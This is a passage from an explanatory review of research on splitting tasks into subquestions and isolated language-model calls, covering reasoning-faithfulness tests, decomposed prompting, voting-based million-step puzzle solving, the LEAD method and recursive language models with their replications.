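| Score for cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy after a wrong suggestion | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Accuracy when examples always favour "A" | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

Separate calls scored best on all four tests, although the differences on the last were small and the researchers attributed the +2.1 to noise. Most of the increase in sensitivity to mistakes came from the subquestion format, since it appeared even within a single call. The improvements in the first and third tests came from isolating the subquestions in separate calls. In a single call, subquestions made the model more likely to go along with the user's wrong suggestion.

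Christiano hoped to keep out harmful arguments by using only small queries. A user's wrong hint is a mild version of such an argument. Withholding the hint from the leaf calls reduced its effect, but the calls above them received it, and accuracy still fell by 9.2 points.

The test with inserted mistakes can also be read less favourably, because a model that detects a mistake and disregards it scores lower for faithfulness than one that uses it. When the answer depends on each step, the reasoning is easier to check, but errors are also more likely to spread. This may partly explain why separate calls were less accurate.

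The study covered one model and four sets of questions. Faithfulness scores also vary a lot with the details of the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a hint in 74.8% of the cases where the hint had influenced its answer, while an earlier study found 39%. The comparison between the three methods is more reliable than any single number, because the study used the same tests for all three. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) argues that models generalize better when trained on isolated subproblems, because they don't see the misleading shortcuts in the full problem.

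### The same comparison with stronger models

In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison of accuracy on nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5. They used 1,433 questions from six sets, which the models had to answer from memory. People checked in advance how each question was split into subquestions, so a bad split could not explain a wrong answer.

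One of the questions is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The model either answered it directly, answered all the subquestions in one call, or answered them in separate calls. With separate calls, the model listed the founding members in one, named their capitals in another and picked the northernmost in a third. None of these calls included the original question. The table gives simple averages over the six sets, calculated here from the published scores for six of the models.

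| Model | Direct answer | Subquestions, one call | Subquestions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | +10.7 points | +14.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1% | +11.0 points | +12.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 points | +11.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 points | −3.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 points | −3.1 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 points | −3.7 points |

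Subquestions helped the three open models a lot, and answering them in separate calls did little harm. Giving GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a correct split into subquestions made almost no difference in one call and lowered accuracy in separate calls. In 2020, Perez and colleagues found the opposite trend, with stronger models gaining more from subquestions.

Part of the contrast arises because "direct" answering differed between the models. GPT-5.1 ran with its built-in reasoning switched on, so it could split the question into subquestions on its own before answering. The open models had to answer immediately, and the prompt with all the subquestions also contained solved examples that the direct prompt lacked. Chain-of-thought prompting might have given the open models much of the same gain.

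Madhwal and colleagues suspect that strong models sometimes reach a right answer by a shortcut. One model answered the full question correctly but failed to recall the intermediate facts when it had to go through them one at a time. Similarly, a person may remember that a film won an award but not who directed it. In such cases, requiring every step loses an answer the model had, much as Christiano expected a group to lose the translator's knowledge of French.

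The study didn't measure faithfulness, so it leaves open whether isolation still makes a strong model's reasoning easier to trust. It did find that splitting questions can help detect errors. When a model's direct answer and its answer through subquestions disagree, the direct answer is much more likely to be wrong. Withholding the answer in those cases usually identified errors better than asking the model whether it was sure, but it cost between five and six times as much as a direct answer. The method can't catch a mistake that the model makes both ways. On CRAG, one of the harder sets, GPT-5.1 gave many of the same wrong answers with both methods, and asking "Are you sure?" worked better.

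## A million-step puzzle solved one step per call

Sending subquestions to separate calls made the strongest models slightly less accurate on factual questions, but separate calls worked far better on a long puzzle with fixed rules. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues had a small OpenAI model make 1,048,575 moves, one per call, with no mistakes in the result. They gave every call the rule for choosing a move, so the experiment tested whether small calls can carry out a plan, not whether they can find one. In 2026, another team showed that the method can fail on a different puzzle, where a model keeps getting the same step wrong.

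### The puzzle and the dispute over it

The Towers of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player has to move all the others to the spare peg, then move the largest, then move the others back on top of it. If T(D) is the number of moves for D disks, then

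T(D) = 2 × T(D − 1) + 1.

One disk takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and D disks take 2^D − 1. Twenty disks therefore take 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) used the puzzle to test reasoning models. The models did well with few disks but failed completely beyond about eight, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), in which the technology company Cognizant announced the million-step result. Critics replied that a full list of moves hit the limit on how much a model can write in one response. If they were right, spreading the list over many calls should have solved the problem.

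Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles of 3 to 10 disks. Each call gave the model the current position and asked for the next few moves, and the next call started from where those moves ended. In another version, two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory of the moves. Over ten attempts at each size, both versions failed consistently from about 8 disks, and the paired copies began to struggle at 4. In most attempts they made only legal moves but looped back and forth without finishing.

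The researchers concluded that the limit on output was only part of the explanation. But their result doesn't show that single moves had become too hard for Gemini, because even rare errors add up over a long puzzle. Eight disks take 255 moves, so a model that gets each move right 99% of the time, with nothing to catch its mistakes, finishes only about 8% of such puzzles. The researchers describe no check on the moves and no rule for choosing them. Accumulated errors may not explain everything, though, because Gemini also wrote less per call on the largest puzzles.

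In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), language models had to pick numbers from a list so that no two were neighbours and the sum was as large as possible. The prompt spelled out the algorithm, but accuracy still fell as the list grew, following the curve that the paper's error model predicted. A steep fall in accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't work out how to solve the problem.

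### Voting on every move

Meyerson and colleagues, who work at Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, call their system MAKER. Each call receives the rules, the positions of all 20 disks, the previous move and a two-part procedure:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

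Until the puzzle is finished, there is always exactly one such move. No disk can go on top of the smallest one, so the move must be between the other two pegs. The smaller of their top disks moves onto the larger, or, if one of the pegs is empty, the top disk on the other moves there. The call returns its move and the resulting position, and a program passes that position to the next call. The calls form a chain rather than a tree, so there is no aggregation at the end.

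To have an even chance of solving the whole puzzle without a mistake, a system can average only about 7 errors per 10 million moves. The model in the experiment, gpt-4.1-mini, made on the order of 1 error per 1,000 moves, so it would make about a thousand over the whole puzzle. MAKER therefore asks the model for each move several times and accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other.

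Suppose there are only two candidate answers, and each vote has a probability *p* of being right. A series of *n* right votes and *n* − *k* wrong ones, in a particular order, has probability *p*^*n* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*). If every vote in the series is switched, the wrong answer wins by *k* instead, with probability (1 − *p*)^*n* × *p*^(*n* − *k*). The first series is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second, whatever the value of *n*. The right answer therefore wins with probability

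1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

For a model that is right 99% of the time, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong decision per move | Expected wrong moves in the puzzle | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | almost 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 107 | almost 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.08 | 34% |
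| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.011 | 98.9% |

So a lead of three leaves about one expected error in the puzzle, and a lead of four leaves about one in a hundred puzzles. The paper's formula for the smallest sufficient lead agrees. To finish *s* steps without an error with probability *t*, *k* must be at least

ln(*t*^(−1/*s*) − 1) / ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

With *p* = 0.99 and *t* = 0.95, this comes to 3.66, which rounds up to 4. The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. For a puzzle a thousand times longer, the lead on each move would need to be only one or two votes larger.

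Asking for one move at a time also keeps voting affordable, because answers count as votes for the same candidate only if they match exactly. If the model gets each move right 99% of the time, only about one response in 23,000 would get 1,000 moves in a row right. By the paper's cost formula, solving the whole puzzle with 1,000 moves per call would cost about 17,000 times as much as with one. That estimate assumes that the program votes on whole blocks. Comparing long answers move by move would waste much less.

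The arithmetic depends on errors being independent. If a model misreads a position the same way every time, more votes won't correct the mistake. MAKER tries to reduce such errors by discarding and resampling responses that show signs of confusion. It rejects any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, including one whose new position doesn't contain each of the disks from 1 to 20 exactly once. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. In one rejected response, the model wrongly considered moving a disk that lay under the smallest one, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and kept contradicting itself until it reached the 2,048-token limit.

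### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues first tested models on random single steps. Some small models without built-in reasoning made about as few errors as larger reasoning models, and error rates changed little as the number of disks grew. The reasoning model o3-mini had the lowest error rate of the OpenAI models tested, and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token. But after allowing for the votes each model would need, the researchers estimated that gpt-4.1-mini would cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but the service that ran it was less reliable.

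They calculated that gpt-4.1-mini needed a lead of three votes for a 95% chance of a perfect solution. By their formula, three is the smallest lead that suffices for per-step error rates between about 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 270. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, about one attempt in 950 would contain a mistake.

The run needed at least three valid responses per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The shortest response in the first round of voting had 256 tokens, so the model probably wrote over 800 million tokens. All 1,048,575 accepted moves were correct. The result would have been the same if MAKER had accepted the first answer to get three votes.

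Most moves needed only the first three votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. Two wrong answers put disk 13 on disk 14, because the model had read a stack upside down and mistaken its bottom disk for the top one. These answers gave different resulting positions, so their votes counted separately. If the positions had matched, the votes would have been combined, making it harder for the right answer to win.

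In two trial runs on the same 10,000 random steps, no step had gone wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, the first two votes on a step were both wrong much more often than they would have been if errors were independent, at least before the program rejected suspicious responses. Rejecting those responses removed some of the repeated errors, and the researchers thought it might be critical to success on other long tasks.

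### What the model did not have to work out

The researchers supplied the strategy and the split into moves. They note that language models asked to solve the puzzle without a strategy most often suggest this one, so it wasn't beyond the models. But no call in the experiment had to come up with it. Cognizant described the result as "flawless execution of a known plan" and named planning as the next step. On grade-school word problems, by contrast, most of the work was splitting up the problem.

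The puzzle also suits isolated calls unusually well because each call needs only the previous move and three short lists of numbers to find the next move, however many moves came before. A novel can't be summarized that briefly without losing details that may matter later.

In *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, Kar and Kumar (2025) object that real work seldom comes already divided into its smallest steps. They also criticize MAKER for relying on repeated calls to be reliable and never improving through experience. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the steps in advance, and say that how to find good splits automatically is an open question.

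They also answer two objections to using the Towers of Hanoi as a benchmark. One is that a computer program can already solve it. They reply that they wanted to study how models cope with growing numbers of steps, not to solve the puzzle. This is a good reason to use the puzzle to measure reliability, but the objection still applies to the claim about general reasoning. A few lines of ordinary code follow the same procedure perfectly, so each call did no more than such code does. The experiment therefore demonstrates in practice the weaker point that a model can run any program by answering tiny questions, provided that somebody has written the program.

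The other objection is that a single mistake ruins the solution, whereas most real tasks can still succeed after a few. The researchers reply that allowing no mistakes forces them to address rare errors that others might overlook, and that some safety-critical systems can't tolerate any. The strict standard makes the success more impressive, but it also makes failures on the puzzle a poor guide to performance on tasks where somebody can notice and correct mistakes.

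In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model choose how to split the task. Some calls proposed ways to divide a task into two simpler ones and combine their answers, other calls voted on the proposals, and the process repeated down to a fixed depth. With enough voting, gpt-4.1-mini solved every test multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This method is closer to what Christiano had in mind, since the same steps could in principle apply to any task. But the researchers tested it only on multiplication, and textbooks have long taught a way to split multiplication problems into simpler ones.

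The paper leaves open whether some important problems have no usable split, or have one that would take too much computation to find. Its reason for optimism is that a computer chip already breaks everything a language model does into primitive operations. The hope is that between those operations and the whole task there is a level where the pieces are small but still expressed in language. The chip's operations don't show that such a level exists, because they can depend on a network trained on far more text than any small call contains.

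### When a model keeps getting one step wrong

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one. In the two-candidate formula, if *p* is 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the required lead is three votes and less than 2% of the time when it is ten. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports steps where the most likely answer is wrong in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping.

The board is a row of cells with *n* red checkers on the left, *n* blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. The checkers must swap sides by sliding into the empty cell or jumping into it over one checker of the other colour, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé put the strategy in every prompt and compared three methods on this puzzle and the Towers of Hanoi: writing the whole solution in one call, writing as many moves as possible before a new call continues, and making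 each move in an isolated call. Isolated calls generally did best, except that GPT-5.2 did better on larger puzzles when it could write several moves per call.

On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any step. On Checkers Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time once there were 12 checkers per side. When it failed, the model usually chose the right move but miscopied the board. When a checker joined a long row of the same colour, o4-mini tended to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one.

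Full isolation makes such an error permanent. The next call starts from the damaged board and has no earlier board to compare it with, so all later calls build on the error.

LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose, gives some calls a little more context:

1. Several isolated calls predict the next move and board. If they all agree, the program accepts their answer.
2. If they disagree, new calls predict eight moves in a row, some starting from the current board and others from the board one move earlier.
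3. The program discards any prediction that conflicts with moves it has already accepted. The remaining predictions vote on the disputed move until one answer leads by three.

A step that is hard as the first move of a response can be easy in the middle of one. With 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50% of the time when its response started with that step, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

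The table shows how often each method solved Checkers Jumping. Both isolated methods made one move per call, and the voting version required a lead of three votes.

| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | Isolated calls | Isolated calls with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
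| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The voting results for GPT-5.2 rise and fall as the puzzle grows. Error compounding alone would make them fall steadily, so a few hard steps probably decide the outcome. These steps differed from model to model, which suggests that combining votes from several models might help. LEAD wasn't always better than ordinary voting. With 14 checkers per side, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 84% of puzzles using LEAD and all of them using voting. With 16 per side, it solved 60% using LEAD and none using voting.

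Starting from different boards mattered more than looking ahead. With 13 checkers per side, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76% to 28% when its predictions stopped at the disputed move, and to 0% when they all started from the current board. However, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per puzzle at that size, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting.

These results are stronger evidence against complete isolation than against splitting, since LEAD's calls still contain only one board and a few moves. The comparison also left out MAKER's rejection of suspicious responses. A board with a missing or extra checker has the wrong length, so a count would have caught the most common errors. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers, like the disks in the Towers of Hanoi, might prevent many of these errors. But a count can't catch every repeated mistake, since both wrong answers at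 step 10,241 of the million-step run contained all 20 disks exactly once.

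## Language models that split long inputs and call themselves

In the million-step puzzle, the researchers wrote the plan and the model only carried it out. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, December 2025) describes a system, called a recursive language model (RLM), in which the model writes its own program for splitting a long input and calling models on the pieces. On one task, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.1 to 76 out of 100. However, the model achieved more than half of that gain by running code without calling other models, and later tests have given conflicting results on how much the calls add.

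### A program around the model

The RLM loads the input into a coding environment as a variable and then repeats a short cycle:

1. The model receives the length of the input, a short sample of it and instructions for working with it.
2. The model writes Python code, for example to print a passage, search for a word or cut the text into pieces. The code can also call a language model on any piece, inside a loop if necessary, and store the answers in new variables.
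3. The environment runs the code and shows the model the beginning of whatever the code printed. The model then writes more code.
4. The cycle ends when the model writes an answer or names a variable that contains one.

One test question asked who won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. It came with 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times what GPT-5 can take in one call. GPT-5 searched them for several words that weren't in the question, including "dinengdeng", a Filipino stew, and "La Union", a Philippine province, and found an article about the festival. A model call on that article returned the winner's name, and two more calls confirmed it. The whole run cost about 8 cents. Its success depended largely on what GPT-5 already knew about the Philippines.

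In Wu and colleagues' experiment with novels, a program split every book by the same rule, regardless of its content. In an RLM, the model can look at the input first, choose a split that suits the question, and change it if the results look wrong.

Earlier agents could also run code and call other models, but many put the whole input into the main model's context, which soon fills up. They also tend to require the model to write each request separately, whereas a few lines of RLM code can start thousands of calls. Since an RLM can return a variable, its answer can be longer than the model could write in one response.

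The model's instructions guide how it splits the input by giving example strategies, such as asking the same question about every chunk and then combining the answers, or reading a book section by section while keeping notes. Zhang and colleagues varied these examples in one test and found that they greatly improved both the model's first split and its final score, even when an example had nothing to do with the task. The model often recovered from a bad first split, but a good first split still mattered.

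All four main tasks used the same instructions, apart from a warning added for one model. This is much closer to the general claim than least-to-most prompting, which needed new examples for each subject. But the calls can be large. The instructions describe each as able to handle around 500,000 characters and encourage the model to use that capacity. One of the test inputs had only about 77,000 characters, so a single call could have read all of it. A fair test of the general claim would not allow any call to read the whole input.

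### Tasks that grow at different rates

Zhang and colleagues chose tasks by how the work grows as the input gets longer. When the task is to find one phrase hidden in unrelated text, the amount of relevant material is the same however long the text is, and GPT-5 did this well by itself. BrowseComp-Plus, the set that contains the festival question, is harder because each answer combines facts from several documents, but the number of relevant documents stays about the same when irrelevant ones are added.

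Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (*Oolong*, 2025) built the OOLONG benchmark to test whether models can draw conclusions from a large collection of items when nearly every line matters. Zhang and colleagues used the part made of trivia questions, one per line, each with a date and a user number. The answer to each question belongs to one of six categories, such as a person, a place or a number, but the input doesn't say which. The model might have to report whether questions with number answers are more common than questions with description answers among 3,182 such lines. When the model has to give a count, being off by *n* scores 0.75^*n*, so a count that is off by five still scores about 0.24.

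Categorizing a single line is easy. When Bertsch and colleagues supplied the correct category for every line, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, depending on the model. The hard part was finding and counting the relevant lines, which ordinary code does perfectly once it has the categories. They acknowledge that a program could solve this half of their benchmark by calling a model on each line and adding up the results, but say that people who use language models rarely divide up their files this way. For an RLM, OOLONG therefore tests whether the model will find a way to split the input that is fairly obvious to a programmer.

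OOLONG-Pairs is Zhang and colleagues' variant of OOLONG, with 20 questions about pairs. One is to list every pair of users who have each asked a question whose answer is a number or a place. An input of 787 lines contains 309,291 pairs of lines, and doubling its length roughly quadruples that figure. The answers can also be long, with one listing 10,731 pairs of users.

In practice, no model has to compare all those pairs. In a run that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, model calls sorted the lines into categories in batches, and a short nested loop in code then formed the pairs. The number of lines the models had to read grew only in proportion to the input, and the loop ran in a few milliseconds.

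### Results with GPT-5

Recursion depth is the number of levels of calls allowed below the first model. At depth 0, the model can run code but can't call another model. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths it can also call models with their own coding environments. GPT-5 was the main model in these tests, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered its calls. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about large collections of code.

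| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with repeated summarizing | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

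Only the OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs results allow a fair comparison with one-pass processing, because their inputs (131,000 and 32,000 tokens, respectively) fit in GPT-5's context window. GPT-5 on its own scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the inputs, at 6 to 11 million tokens, did not fit.

On OOLONG, running code without further model calls lowered the score by 8 points. Code can't determine whether the answer to a trivia question is a person or a place, and Zhang and colleagues saw runs without calls use keywords instead. Allowing calls raised the score by 20 points, or 10 of the 50 questions. Going from depth 1 to depth 3 added only 2 points, or one question.

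The results differ on OOLONG-Pairs. GPT-5 alone scored almost nothing, which isn't surprising when an answer may run to thousands of pairs. With code but no calls, it scored 43.9, probably because a program can build a long list and return it without the model having to write it out. The score rose to 58.0 with calls and to 76.0 with greater depth. The average cost per question barely rose with depth, from $0.33 at depth 1 to $0.39 at depth 3, so the model may not have used the extra levels much. Runs above depth 1 also had longer instructions about when to delegate. With only 20 questions, the gain from greater depth is promising but not firm evidence that deeper recursion helps.

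Search needed little recursion. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, beat every version of the RLM on the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus when it had the documents in a file. But it scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs, so being able to run code isn't enough by itself. Where the input is stored also matters. CodeAct, an agent that can run code and call models but reads the whole input into its own context, scored 40.0 on OOLONG and 28.4 on OOLONG-Pairs.

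On OOLONG, an RLM at depth 1 cost $0.43 per question on average, three times as much as GPT-5 alone. On BrowseComp-Plus it cost $0.99, less than the $1.50 to $2.75 that Zhang and colleagues estimated for GPT-5-mini to read all the documents once. Costs varied widely, and across the tasks a few very long runs accounted for much of the average.

### How much the calls add

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2026) retested the same system in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*. They ran it with and without further calls on three of the four tasks, using GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, a large open model from Alibaba. The table shows how many points the system gained or lost with calls allowed at depth 1, calculated from the scores in the two papers.

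| Model and task | Zhang and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | +3.3 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | −10.0 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | +4.5 | +6.6 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, the two papers differ on whether calls help or hurt. On OOLONG, calls helped every time, which supports Zhang and colleagues' view that calls matter most when nearly every line has to be read. But the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Without calls, GPT-5 scored 36.0 in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 50.5 in Alizadeh and colleagues'. With 50 questions, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could explain much of the difference.

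Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that most of the RLM's gains come from letting a model handle its input through code rather than from recursion. This is convincing for search and for questions about computer code, but less so for dense inputs, because they didn't test OOLONG-Pairs, where the original paper found its largest gain from deeper recursion.

Their alternative has the model write eight programs for the same question instead of one. It favours the answer that most of the programs agree on, but also considers how confident the model said it was and how long it reasoned. With GPT-5 and no further calls, this scored 60.7 on OOLONG, compared with 53.0 for a single RLM run that could make calls. The eight programs run at the same time, so the method takes little longer than a single run, but it uses far more computation. Adding calls raised the score to 65.5.

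They also tested the RLM on a wider range of material. It did better on code and tables than on long dialogues and documents, where the answer depends more on understanding the whole text than on finding the right part. For inputs under 131,000 tokens, it often did worse than the model alone. Zhang and colleagues had found that the RLM beat GPT-5 at every length above about 16,000 tokens, but they made that comparison on three artificial tasks that involve searching, counting or listing. Both findings can be true if splitting helps with fairly short inputs on such tasks, but only with much longer inputs, or not at all, on ordinary reading.

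### When deeper recursion hurts

Qwen3-Coder gained much less from depth than GPT-5 did:

| Maximum depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

At depth 2, Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score was 10 points lower than the 36.0 it achieved with no RLM. Zhang and colleagues blame programming mistakes. Qwen3-Coder's code contained many more syntax errors than GPT-5's, even in runs that ended with the right answer. Only the first model writes code at depth 1, but at depth 2 the models it calls can write code too, so each of them may fail and pass the failure back up. Errors compound here as well, but they come from badly written programs instead of wrong answers. Programming mistakes can't fully explain the lower score, because the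 same change raised the BrowseComp-Plus score by 23 points.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small replication, found that deeper recursion hurt the performance of two other models, the open DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. Wang tested them on 20 questions per task, with OOLONG inputs of at most 65,000 tokens.

| Task and model | Alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one item, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
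| Finding one item, Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Wang's own notes undermine his view that DeepSeek's rise from 0.0 to 42.1 was a gain in reasoning. Without the RLM, DeepSeek had found the answers but scored zero because it wrote long explanations where the test required a fixed format. Kimi K2, which followed the format, did far better without the RLM.

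When asked at depth 2 for the "magic numbers" hidden in a text, DeepSeek ignored the text and listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. On another question at that depth, it spent more than 12 minutes on repeated checks. The average time to find one item rose from 3.6 seconds for DeepSeek alone to 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2. With one run of 20 questions, small differences in score could easily be chance (60.0 and 55.0 differ by one question), but the increase in time is too large to be chance.

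A theoretical result also gives reason to doubt that one or two extra levels of recursion matter much. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) considers a related design, call-and-return models, which open and close subtasks as they write. It proves that a single model that manages its own context, for example by summarizing it, can solve any problem that these models can solve with recursion to a fixed depth.

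### Long problems with short statements

An RLM can also split a problem that is short to state but long to solve. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with interdependent parts, drawn from five subjects. They ran the RLM with and without hints about how to decompose the problems. They also gave GPT-5.2 alone similar hints, without the details about calling other models.

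| Method | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM, depth 1, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the overall score rose, but mathematics fell from 26.0 to 5.6 and computer science from 40.4 to 11.0. Logic and chess rose steeply, and they are also the subjects where a short program that tries every possibility can do most of the solving. Zhang and colleagues published no result on this benchmark for an RLM without further calls, so the scores don't show how much of the benefit came from calls and how much from code.

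The hints are more than a page long and begin "Orchestrate; don't solve". They tell the model to proceed as follows:

1. Have one call list the parts of the problem and which parts depend on which.
2. Send out every part whose inputs are ready, each with all the information it needs.
3. Check each answer, for example by asking again in different words, before any other part uses it.
4. Store the checked answers and assemble the final one by looking them up.

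The hints forbid the main model to do any mathematics or write code that solves a problem, and they include a warning that models which only think harder in the coding environment score close to 0%. This warning probably describes what went wrong in mathematics without the hints, and it suggests that somebody wrote the hints after watching the system fail.

This is the paper's most interesting result for the general claim. The instructions amount to split, answer, check and combine, and contain almost nothing about any particular subject. With them, the RLM beat GPT-5.2 on its own in all five subjects. If the model obeyed the ban on solving by code, the 99.0 in chess and logic also came from model calls rather than programs that tried every possibility.

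However, the hints tell the planning call to copy each subquestion word for word from the problem, so many of these problems evidently already have their parts written out. The planner then only has to read the structure instead of discovering it, which was hard for the models in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. In mathematics, GPT-5.2 alone with hints scored 37.0, higher than the 32.0 of the RLM with hints. Most of the benefit there came from the hints, and separate calls may have lowered the score by a few points.

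In the other four subjects, the same kind of advice made GPT-5.2 on its own perform worse, and its logic score dropped from 53.6 to 19.1. Zhang and colleagues think it got confused trying to follow the plan within a single response. A good split may therefore help only a system that can keep the parts separate.

### Where the runs went wrong

Zhang and colleagues list several things that didn't work. Given the instructions written for GPT-5, Qwen3-Coder tried to make a call for everything and made thousands of calls on simple tasks, so it needed the added warning about cost. Qwen3-8B, a small model, struggled because it wasn't good enough at programming, although its OOLONG score rose from 0 to 24. A larger Qwen model with built-in reasoning improved only from 30 to 38 on OOLONG, partly because its reasoning used up the output limit before it finished. The RLM also ran slowly because it made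 calls one at a time.

The system recognizes a final answer by a special label, but some models sometimes put that label on a plan for their next steps. Zhang and colleagues expect training to fix this, since none of the tested models had been trained to work as an RLM.

In one run on OOLONG-Pairs, Qwen3-Coder split the task well but did not use the result. It sorted the lines, formed the pairs and stored a complete answer in a variable. It then repeated the whole process five more times to check the result. When finally told to answer, it wrote out a wrong answer instead of returning the variable.

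In another run, Qwen3-Coder had to compare how common two categories were among 3,182 lines, with explicit instructions not to estimate. Its program stopped after 1,000 lines but still got the comparison right. A correct answer to this kind of OOLONG question therefore doesn't prove that the system read every line.

Zhang and colleagues add that nobody has tested RLMs much on harder and more natural tasks, and that the best way to keep the number of calls from growing too quickly is still unknown.

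### Newer models and messier text

Some models newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, need less help with long lists. In the revised version of their paper, Bertsch and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.4 by itself on OOLONG inputs of 128,000 tokens, while GPT-5 scored 46.4. The best RLM built on GPT-5 scored 58.0, but Zhang and colleagues tested it on a different set of lines, so its score isn't directly comparable with Gemini 3 Pro's.

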